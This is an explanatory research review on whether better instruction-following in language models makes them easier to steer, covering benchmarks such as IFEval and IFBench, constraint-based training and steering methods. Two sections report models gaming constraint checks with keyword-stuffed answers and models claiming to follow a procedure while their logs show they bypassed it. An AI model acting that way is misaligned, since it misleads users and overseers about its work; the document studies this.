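# Instruction-following and steerability in large language models: whether gains in one carry over to the other

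## What instruction-following and steerability mean

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user or developer enters. Instruction-following means producing output that meets the requirements stated in the prompt, and tests usually mark each requirement as met or not met. Steerability is how well a person can direct a model to a specific outcome, across the range of outcomes people may want. Models keep scoring higher on tests of instruction-following, but it is less clear whether that progress also makes them easier to steer.

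Suppose a teacher has a short, chatty passage about cats and wants a more demanding version for older pupils. She asks a model to "make this harder to read". The model does so by using longer sentences and rarer words, but it also doubles the passage's length and makes it sound like an official notice. Her request didn't rule out either change, and a checker that tested only reading difficulty would pass the result, but she wanted a passage that was still chatty and fit on the same worksheet.

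Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured the slide into formality in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. When they asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model for text that was harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text also became more formal. Either score can rise without the other, because their reading-difficulty score depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word, while their formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech. A text can therefore have long sentences and long words and still be informal.

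### An instruction is a partial description of a goal

Chang and colleagues write the evaluation of a model in a general form that makes the difference exact. A person has a goal $z^*$ and puts it into words as a prompt $x$. The model $f$ returns an output $y$, and a scoring function $\ell$ compares the output with the goal. The result is an average over goals, wordings and outputs:

$$\text{metric}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z^*}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \mid z^*}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\;\ell(y, z^*)$$

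An instruction-following test simplifies this in two ways. The scoring function returns only yes or no, and the test's writer puts the whole goal into the prompt, so checking $y$ against $x$ amounts to checking it against $z^*$. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) defines precise instruction-following along these lines, as performing a task, such as summarising, while meeting one or more constraints that a program can verify, such as using a given word at least three times.

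A steerability test specifies the user's goal separately from the prompt. Chang and colleagues score each output by its steering error, the distance between what the user wanted and what the model produced, so an output can be slightly or badly off. They split this error into too much or too little of the requested change, and change nobody requested. They also weight every combination of goals equally, whereas a test built from ordinary chat logs would mostly contain common requests such as "more formal and longer" and few rare ones such as "more formal but shorter".

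A prompt often states only part of what its writer wants. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators hired to reproduce a fully specified instruction through a chat interface conveyed all of it 34% of the time. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call the omission of essential requirements underspecification, and note that it leaves "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" open. In their example, a developer's prompt for a travel adviser sets the task and a friendly tone and forbids handling bookings, but leaves out visa rules and weather warnings, which a traveller would want.

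When a prompt leaves out a requirement, the model falls back on its defaults, which sometimes meet the requirement anyway. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, stating each one in some prompts and omitting it from others. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This happened most often with format requirements (70.7% of cases) and least often with conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations (22.9%). So a person whose wishes happen to match the defaults can get what they want with a short prompt, and may mistake this for steerability.

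Writing down every requirement only partly helps. In the same study, accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the prompt listed more of them. Users' goals are also often latent or hard to articulate, as Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. Someone may recognise the right picture or paragraph on sight without being able to describe it in advance. They define steerability as how well a user with a specific goal can guide a model to it, and they measure this separately from whether the model can produce that output.

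### Other uses of the word, and two ways to steer

Definitions of steerability vary, and the choice of definition can settle part of the question of whether gains carry over before anyone runs an experiment. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) counts instruction-following as the most basic form of steerability, alongside role-play, personalisation and adherence to a community's norms. On this definition, a gain in instruction-following is already a gain in steerability. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far prompting can shift a model's behaviour from its baseline. A model that becomes extremely agreeable whenever someone asks for "slightly more agreeable" would score well on this measure but badly on a measure of distance from the requested behaviour.

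A narrower notion is in-context steerability, the ability to use descriptions or examples in the prompt to override the model's own tendencies. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. A user relies on this ability when she pastes in old emails to get a new one in her own style. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates it from default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt gives no hint of what the user wants. Default behaviour alone reveals little about steerability, because a model that suggests recipes with meat by default may still switch easily once told that the user is vegan.

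Everything so far has been prompt steering, which directs a model through its input text. Activation steering leaves the input unchanged and alters the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, 2026) write prompt steering as $M(p_g \| x)$, where the model $M$ receives a text $p_g$ describing the wanted trait $g$, followed by the ordinary input $x$. For activation steering, they modify the activations with a vector that represents the trait.

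Miehling and colleagues described activation steering and further training as generally more effective than prompting. Xu and colleagues, however, found prompting more effective than activation steering on the three models they tested. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10 on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines expression of the trait, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The best of three activation methods scored 2.56, and the model scored 0.81 with no steering. This report focuses mainly on prompt steering because, as Miehling and colleagues also note, most users cannot access a model's internals. Instruction-following also works through the prompt, so prompt steering is the natural place to look for gains that carry over.

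### The training stages

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage may affect instruction-following and steerability differently. The first stage produces the base model, which learns only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base version learned from about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Olmo developers mixed instruction data into the later part of this stage to prepare the model for what followed, which blurs the boundary between base training and the later stages.

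The rest of training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model requests paired with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. Dierking and colleagues note that, at its limit, this objective puts all the probability on the one response in the training data, even when other responses would be just as good.

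Preference optimisation trains the model toward responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective straight from pairs of better and worse responses. The objective rewards preferred responses and penalises drift away from the starting model, and its ideal solution has a simple form:

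$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drift. Small differences in reward can turn into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward. The trained model gives that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 10$, and about 148 times as often at $\beta = 50$. This is useful if the other answer is wrong, but if it is only less popular, a user who wants it may have to work harder to get it.

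The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the output and gives the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier open model family, introduced it. RLVR suits mathematics, where a program can compare answers, and instructions that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues reward a model for each constraint it satisfies, so the training signal is nearly the same quantity as the benchmark score. They also noticed a drawback. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models would prioritise the recipe, but models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint.

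### The 2024 claim and three readings of it

This report's question about whether gains carry over comes from *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, a short paper by Trenton Chang, Jenna Wiens, Tobias Schnabel and Adith Swaminathan at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. They observed that instruction-following keeps improving and wrote that "such gains may not necessarily translate to steerability". They proposed a goal-based measure of steerability, applied it to text rewriting, and concluded that recent models were not steerable, chiefly because the models made changes nobody had asked for.

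The finding is carefully worded and supports less than a quick reading suggests. Models could be poor at steerability and still get better at it with every gain in instruction-following. Testing the claim requires deciding which of at least three meanings of "carry over" to use.

To say that gains in instruction-following carry over to steerability may mean that models which score higher on the first also score higher on the second, that successive versions of one model improve on both, or that training for instruction-following causes steerability to improve. One of these can be true without another. Larger models might do better on both tests simply because they are larger, with neither skill helping the other. Instruction training might also improve steerability while another part of the same update, such as heavy preference optimisation, cancels the improvement, so that users of the new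 version see no gain.

A comparison across models needs instruction-following and steerability scores for many of the same models, from several developers, and should adjust for size and general ability. It also needs an instruction-following test on which the models still score differently. In results from Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B and its vision-language counterpart score 86.5 and 85.5 on IFEval, the most popular test of checkable constraints, but 37.3 and 55.1 on IFBench, a newer test with unfamiliar constraints. The correlation with steerability could therefore be quite different depending on which test is used.

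Evidence about successive versions has to come from applying the same two tests to each version in one model line. Public releases allow a rough comparison of this kind. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 and found that updates were more likely to improve how well the models met requirements stated in the prompt, but could make them worse at meeting unstated ones. For instance, outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be skimmable than those from the May version. This evidence is only suggestive because it concerns default behavior, and a user who notices the change might get skimmable outputs by asking for them.

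Comparing checkpoints saved between training stages gives a more detailed view. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that developers have released such checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 from Olmo 3. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a training method, because each stage changes the data as well as the method. The Olmo 3 line for ordinary conversation also starts from a model already tuned for step-by-step reasoning, so its first checkpoint has had two rounds of instruction tuning.

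Only an experiment can establish whether improving instruction-following changes steerability. Researchers would train copies of one model for instruction-following, confirm that instruction-following rose, and measure steerability before and after. They would also train other copies for just as long on something else, to rule out the effect of extra training. Dierking and colleagues used this kind of control to study a different cause. They trained copies of a model toward opposite ends of a cultural value and tested steerability at checkpoints during training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained for instruction-following and raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval. Their comparison also covered chat quality, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, but not steerability.

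Much of the material for a joint test is already public. Ettinger and colleagues applied RLVR directly to the Olmo 3 base model in separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and a general mix, and released the 7-billion-parameter models. If the instruction-following model is easier to steer than the mathematics and code models, that would be direct evidence for a causal link, at least at that size.

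## What instruction-following benchmarks measure and how far their gains generalise

The claim that instruction-following keeps improving rests on a handful of tests, mainly IFEval, which Google researchers released in November 2023. Knowing whether those gains carry over to other instructions helps in judging whether they carry over to steerability. A model's score may rise because the model has become better at doing what people ask, or because its developers trained it on the two dozen kinds of requirement in the test.

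### How IFEval checks a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses only instructions that a short program can check, because human grading is slow and hard to reproduce, and judge models make errors of their own. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone", on which graders could reasonably disagree. Its 25 templates cover length (at least, around or at most N words), wording or punctuation (include these keywords, use no commas), and format (N bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, the whole response in JSON).

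To build the test's 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to help remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and reword the remaining prompts. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

One of their sample prompts describes a new time zone, 5 minutes and 28 seconds ahead of UTC, and asks for a funny name for it. The prompt also tells the model to begin its response by repeating the request word for word. The checking program compares the start of the response with the request. The sample response opens with the request and then suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28", so it passes. No program checks whether the name is funny, so a dull name would also pass.

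Suppose the model had instead opened with a line such as "Sure, here it is:". The response would now fail, because its first words are not the request. This is the strict score. Zhou and colleagues worried that strict checks reject some responses over trivial details, for instance when a model puts a required closing sentence in bold and the formatting marks break an exact match. They therefore added a loose score, which runs the same check on eight versions of the response:

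$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \max_{t = 1,\dots,8} \; \text{strict}(T_t(r), c)$$

Here $r$ is the response, $c$ is the instruction, and strict returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The eight versions $T_t(r)$, which include the unedited response, come from combining three optional edits that delete the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line, or the last line. The response passes if any version passes.

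In the time-zone example, deleting "Sure, here it is:" puts the request back at the top, and the response passes the loose check. But the prompt had forbidden any words before the request, so the loose score counts a real violation as compliance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

The benchmark also scores responses in two ways. If a prompt contains three instructions and the response follows two, the instruction-level score is two out of three, but the prompt-level score is zero. Under the strict check, the first results showed GPT-4 following 83.6% of instructions and fully satisfying 76.9% of prompts. PaLM 2 Small, a much smaller Google model, fully satisfied 43.1% of prompts.

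Those numbers are now out of date. Pyatkin and colleagues note that by 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%. In June 2026 the top entry on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, was the open model Qwen3.5-27B at 95%. Scores that high leave little room for a stronger model to do measurably better.

### Unfamiliar constraints and the 2026 scores

High IFEval scores could reflect a general skill at following instructions or practice on the benchmark's 25 templates. Some developers have certainly practised on them. For example, Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite, describes making synthetic training data with constraints from IFEval's list.

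Their benchmark, IFBench, keeps the form of the test but uses 58 new constraints. Some came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover core skills such as counting, copying from the prompt and manipulating words or sentences. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every interrogative one. The researchers made 300 prompts by attaching the constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and having human annotators check that each pairing made sense. In a multi-turn version, the model first answers the request and then rewrites its answer to meet the constraint.

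Many leading models of the time scored 80% or more on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Even a model not trained specifically for either test would probably do worse on IFBench's sentence ratios than on IFEval's instruction to avoid commas.

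One of their training experiments better separates unfamiliarity from difficulty. They trained a model on IFEval's constraints but used different numbers from the test. For example, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range or on a wider range that included it. All the models took the same test, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The model's ability to keep to a sentence limit depended partly on which limits it had trained on.

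Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, ranks xAI's Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built IFBench, reported in May that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while three Claude models from Anthropic scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, one of those three, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability, and GPT-5.5 scored only three points higher.

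IFBench therefore measures something other than overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that complex instruction-following overlaps little with what most laboratories train for, and that it rarely improves as a side effect of training on coding or tool use. If he is right, a high IFBench score partly reflects a developer's decision to train for this skill.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 had presented IFBench as an exception to the usual pattern of benchmarks saturating within about six months. IFBench's constraints and checking code have also been public since 2025, so a score of 83% in 2026 is weaker evidence of skill with unseen constraints than the same score would have been at release. The scores don't show whether any developer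 trained on the constraints or code.

### Training a model on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also used RLVR, in a method they call IF-RLVR, to see how far training on such checks generalises. They took requests from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data and added one to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and from 29 new templates they wrote for training, none of which appears in IFBench.

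For each prompt the model writes 16 responses, and programs check every constraint in each. The training algorithm, GRPO, then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. The reward for one response to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the program's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developers set. If each constraint is worth 1, a response that meets four out of five earns 4. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the response does what the base request asked. Nor does it measure steering error, so a response that overshoots what the user had in mind loses nothing.

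The researchers started from the DPO checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The last column of the table shows a variant trained with a second reward.

| Test | After DPO | After IF-RLVR | IF-RLVR plus preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |
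| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | not reported |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 | not reported |

Both instruction-following scores rose a lot, and scores for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning barely changed. But the trained model's score fell by more than a third on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

Pyatkin and colleagues trace this to the tendency to prioritise the constraint over the task, as with the tiramisu recipe. In their most extreme example, the prompt sets a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, and at least six highlighted passages. The model's response keeps repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. A response like this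 passes all four checks if it is long enough, even though it doesn't address the word problem.

They then tested whether the tendency was common. They removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each original response answered what was left. The model scored higher before IF-RLVR than after it, on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will look strange to a judge that isn't shown the rule, even if the user asked for it. The AlpacaEval result is harder to explain this way, because the requests there have no artificial constraints that would force the model to write badly.

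Their proposed remedy is to add a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores the response as a whole. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose the threshold of 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. A response that meets at least one constraint now gains a point if it is also a good answer, and loses half a point if it isn't.

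This restored most of the lost chat quality, but the model kept only about 5 of its 11 extra points on IFEval and fewer than 5 of its 19 on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of this drop, since this run stopped after 1,100 steps and the researchers mention 2,000 as typical. The formula can also still score a bad answer above a good one. If each constraint is worth 1, a string of keywords that meets five constraints earns 4.5, while a good answer that meets three earns 4. The researchers suggest more work on how to combine the rewards.

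### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests for the opposite of what they usually do. Its eight types of instruction reverse conventions found throughout widely used instruction-tuning data, such as tidy formatting, comments in code and correct answers. In one prompt, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using lists or dividing the text into paragraphs. In another, it must answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. Others require deliberate typos or code without comments.

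Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models produced more across 23 subject areas, and experts reviewed the results. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Judge models grade most of them because a program can't. After the researchers picked the best judge for each type and refined its instructions, the judges' scores matched human experts' 98% of the time.

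OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English half, with 75.7%. GPT-5 scored 73.7%, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored only 40.3%. The Qwen model ranked fifth on IFEval among the models compared, but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. It succeeded on 21.7% of requests for unusual formatting, like the one about physique. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the English questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers. These are failures of in-context steerability as well as instruction-following, because the user states what she wants and the model follows its own tendencies instead.

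Models that reason before answering generally did better. The "thinking" version of the same Qwen model scored 54.2% in English and 70.6% in Chinese, against 40.3% and 43.3% for the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model notice and resist its habits. On the flawed-question type, though, the thinking version scored 5.9% in English, against 34.8% for the ordinary version. One such question is about how many televisions two workshops will assemble in 20 days. The correct total is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and a good response has to point this out. A model that picks the nearest option is arguably following the instruction, so a low score on this type means something different from a low score on typos or formatting.

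The researchers acknowledge that many of their instructions have no practical use, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. They also blame instruction tuning for the failures, but did not test that explanation directly. They compared finished models, which differ in much besides their instruction-tuning data, rather than checkpoints from before and after instruction tuning.

### Instructions that leave no trace in the output

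Some instructions specify how to do a task. For example, an auditor may want an assistant to open fifty files one at a time, because skimming them in bulk makes errors easier to miss. The assistant's summary may read the same either way, so checking whether it followed the instruction requires the log of its tool calls.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested six models on instructions of this kind, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He defines the compliance gap as the rate at which a model says it will follow the procedure minus the rate at which it does so, according to the log. In the default condition, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and bypassed it each time, a gap of 100 percentage points.

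The 0% compliance rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", compliance rose to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Mistral Small. It stayed at 0% for GPT-4o and reached only 10% for Llama 3.3 70B. Mentioning a deadline also raised compliance in every model, to between 30% and 100%. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", so part of the difference may come from how plainly each prompt stated the rule. In a further experiment, a single corrective message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. When Shin removed the tool for reading files in bulk, average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. A user who knows about the problem can therefore often correct it.

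She is unlikely to learn of it from the response. Nine people read the text of 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. The model had followed the procedure in 15 cases, and the majority of readers didn't recognise any of them. Language models acting as judges were right at most 60% of the time, with three categories to choose from.

Compliance also varied by task. Across the six models, it averaged 0% for reading files one by one, 4% for masking personal data before analysing it, 20% for comparing three sources separately, 63% for reporting findings after each file, and 97% for recording a reason for each decision. Shin argues that preference training rewards detailed, helpful text, so models follow a procedure when it produces such text. The results fit this explanation, since the two procedures with the highest compliance both produce text for the user to read. But there are only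 five tasks, and they differ in other ways too.

He also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text, but his argument supports a weaker conclusion. If two runs end in the same text, a reward based on text is the same whether the model followed the procedure or took a shortcut, so something else, such as a tendency to save steps, has to make the shortcut more likely. The study has a single author, only five to ten runs for each combination of conditions, and models that were no longer the newest when it appeared, so the percentages may not describe current systems. The gap in measurement doesn't depend on those percentages, because IFEval and IFBench both grade the final text, and a model could get a perfect score on either while ignoring every instruction about method.

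### Whether a higher score means better instruction-following in general

Pyatkin and colleagues' results are good evidence that broader training solves most of this. None of IFBench's 58 constraints was in their training set, yet the Tülu model's score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Its accuracy went from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word constraints, and from 35.2% to 64.3% on its format constraints. Training on a larger and more varied set of constraints worked better, as did putting several constraints in each prompt. When the researchers started from the Llama 3.1 base model and had it reason before answering, the score reached 54.1. These models therefore do more than memorise templates.

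The model's generalisation is still fairly narrow. The unseen constraints have the same form as the training constraints, a checkable rule attached to a request, and the same team wrote the training set to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying. The researchers also compared GRPO and DPO by training the Tülu model further with each on the same prompts. GRPO's lead shrank from 10 points on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) to about 1 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3), which uses different constraints.

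A later study that used preference optimisation found a similar drop in gains outside IFEval. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, altered one constraint at a time in IFEval's prompts and trained models to tell apart responses that fit the original, the altered version or both. An instruction to write at least 100 words might become one to write at least 200, or at most 50. After training on 433 of the IFEval prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 71.2% to 90.7% on the 108 held-out prompts. Its score rose from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench and from 50.9% to 55.4% on FollowBench, where a judge model grades compliance with constraints such as style and situation.

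Li and colleagues also tested models on altered versions of familiar constraints. AutoIF is an earlier method in which a language model writes both the training instructions and the code to check them. It raised the IFEval score by about three points, which is only about three of the 108 test prompts, and did not improve scores on any of the four kinds of alteration. But it raised the IFBench score by almost five points, so gains don't shrink steadily as instructions become less familiar.

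The clearest case against reading these scores as general is another of Pyatkin and colleagues' models, which they trained by applying IF-RLVR directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, beating Claude 4 Sonnet on IFBench, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute the low score to the missing post-training. But if a model can score this well on IFEval and IFBench while lacking nearly everything else people want from an assistant, those benchmarks can't be measuring instruction-following in general.

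Researchers use "instruction-following" for different quantities, which causes some of the confusion. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, treat a model's instruction-following ability as the probability it assigns to good reference responses, and evaluate it mainly with judge comparisons and tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compared ways of choosing a tenth of a dataset for instruction tuning, and found that different methods improved different abilities. With Llama 3.1 8B and one of their datasets, the IFD method had a higher win rate than DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 (7.6% to 5.3%), but DEITA scored higher on the reasoning test BBH (40.9 to 35.5).

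A higher IFEval or IFBench score shows that a model is more likely to meet a stated requirement that a program can check, which matters to a developer whose software breaks if the output isn't valid JSON. With broad enough training, the improvement extends to unseen requirements of this kind. It doesn't reliably extend to requests that go against the model's usual behaviour, to instructions about method, or to the quality of the answer itself.

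Most steering requests fall outside the part of instruction-following that IF-RLVR improves. "Make this slightly more formal" contains no rule that a program could check, so in that respect it resembles the everyday requests in AlpacaEval more than anything in IFBench. That resemblance alone suggests that IF-RLVR would do little for steerability, and perhaps harm it.

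## The evidence that better instruction-following makes models easier to steer

The simplest argument that gains carry over is that most people steer a model by writing a prompt, which can't work if the model ignores it. A model that follows instructions more reliably should therefore be easier to steer. The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on what the user gets when the model does comply.

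Suppose a model follows a request with probability $f$. When it does, the user gets the outcome she had in mind with probability $a$. When it doesn't, she gets that outcome by luck with probability $b$. Her overall chance is

$$P = fa + (1 - f)b$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.1, raising $f$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts her chance from 45% to 55%, provided $a$ stays the same. If the training that raised $f$ also lowered $a$ to 0.45, her chance would fall to about 42%. The model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained showed a similar tradeoff, meeting more constraints but answering the underlying requests less well. A model that already follows nearly every request also has little to gain from a higher $f$.

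### Prompting compared with activation steering

Better instruction-following matters more for steering if prompts are an effective way to steer, and Xu and colleagues found that prompting beat activation steering overall. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels of detail. In one personality example, the broad target is to express autonomy, the intermediate target is to express it through self-directed choice, and the fine target is to use the word "self-authored". Each level of each domain has eight targets, with 30 test questions per target.

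The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores at each level, from 0 to 4, averaged over the three domains. Each score is a harmonic mean of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings for expression, instruction-following and fluency, so one low rating pulls the score down. DiffMean steers with the average difference between activations on texts with and without the trait, and RePS trains its steering vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers.

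| Level of detail | No steering | Prompting | DiffMean | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Intermediate | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Fine | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Prompting scored near 3 throughout. Both activation methods matched it on broad targets, but on fine targets RePS lost a third of its score and DiffMean did no better than an unsteered model. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed much the same pattern. The main exception was Llama's score of 2.10 for prompting on fine language targets, which rose to 3.15 when the prompt included three examples.

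Other researchers have found the same weakness in activation steering. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered responses as successes or failures. With DiffMean on Qwen3-1.7B, attempts succeeded 10% of the time for surface targets such as emojis or capital letters, compared with 23% for personas and topics.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five constraints that a program can verify. The response had to be all lowercase, be one sentence long, contain no commas, end with a question, or end with the exact words "Hope this helps!". A judge model also checked that the response was coherent and addressed the user's question.

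Prompting succeeded in 95.6% of cases on Qwen3-8B, 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% on Gemma-2-9B. The best methods that alter activations reached 39.3%, 28.0% and 34.0% respectively. None of these methods produced the "Hope this helps!" ending. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the prompted model is given the constraint in words, while the steered model gets only the user's question and is pushed toward the constraint by a vector taken from other examples.

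These results support the premise that prompting is an effective way to steer models. They don't show that models that follow instructions better are easier to steer, because both studies compared prompting with activation steering on the same models. Such a comparison holds each model's instruction-following ability constant, so it can't show the effect of improving that ability.

The targets on which prompting has its largest lead also closely resemble IFEval's. Using the word "self-authored" is a keyword constraint, and IFEval has an instruction to avoid commas. Some steering studies take their targets directly from IFEval. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses IFEval's instructions on JSON, capitalisation, length and word inclusion, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses its format instructions. If a model does well on both IFEval and a steering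 test built from it, the two scores mostly measure the same thing.

Both SteerEval and the constraint test in RealControlBench also request one attribute at a time. Xu and colleagues say they did not test combinations of targets. A single-attribute test can show that a larger or newer model responds more accurately to the request, but miss changes that nobody requested. Chang and colleagues found that larger and newer models barely reduce these unrequested changes.

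Prompting also worked less well when the target was a decision. In another part of RealControlBench, the model had to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or recognise that no available tool would help. An added instruction raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 32.0% to 40.5%, Llama's from 25.7% to 41.0%, and Gemma's from 38.7% to 65.7%. Gemma had the highest score and the largest improvement, although it had been the worst of the three at simple constraints and Qwen the best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and besides following the instruction, the model has to work out what the request is missing. Still, a success rate above 89% on simple constraints didn't guarantee good control over the model's decisions.

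Removing something with a prompt can be harder than adding it. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, 2026) tried to make models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, and to stop them from producing toxic text when a prompt invited it. Prompting beat activation steering at adding the concept, but did worse than all three activation methods at reducing toxicity. The researchers used simple prompts and acknowledge that more sophisticated ones might do better.

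In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison, testing 23 steering methods on two Gemma models. No activation method expressed the target more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. They suggest that prompting may do well because it draws on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. The argument for transfer predicts this, but they did not test the explanation.

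Their results also depend heavily on the prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, prompts that a language model had written for each target raised expression of the target by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 2. A fixed template raised it by 0.77 points and reduced the relevance of the answers by almost three times as much. The model was the same in both cases, so a user can gain some steerability from better prompts without any improvement in the model's instruction-following.

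### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

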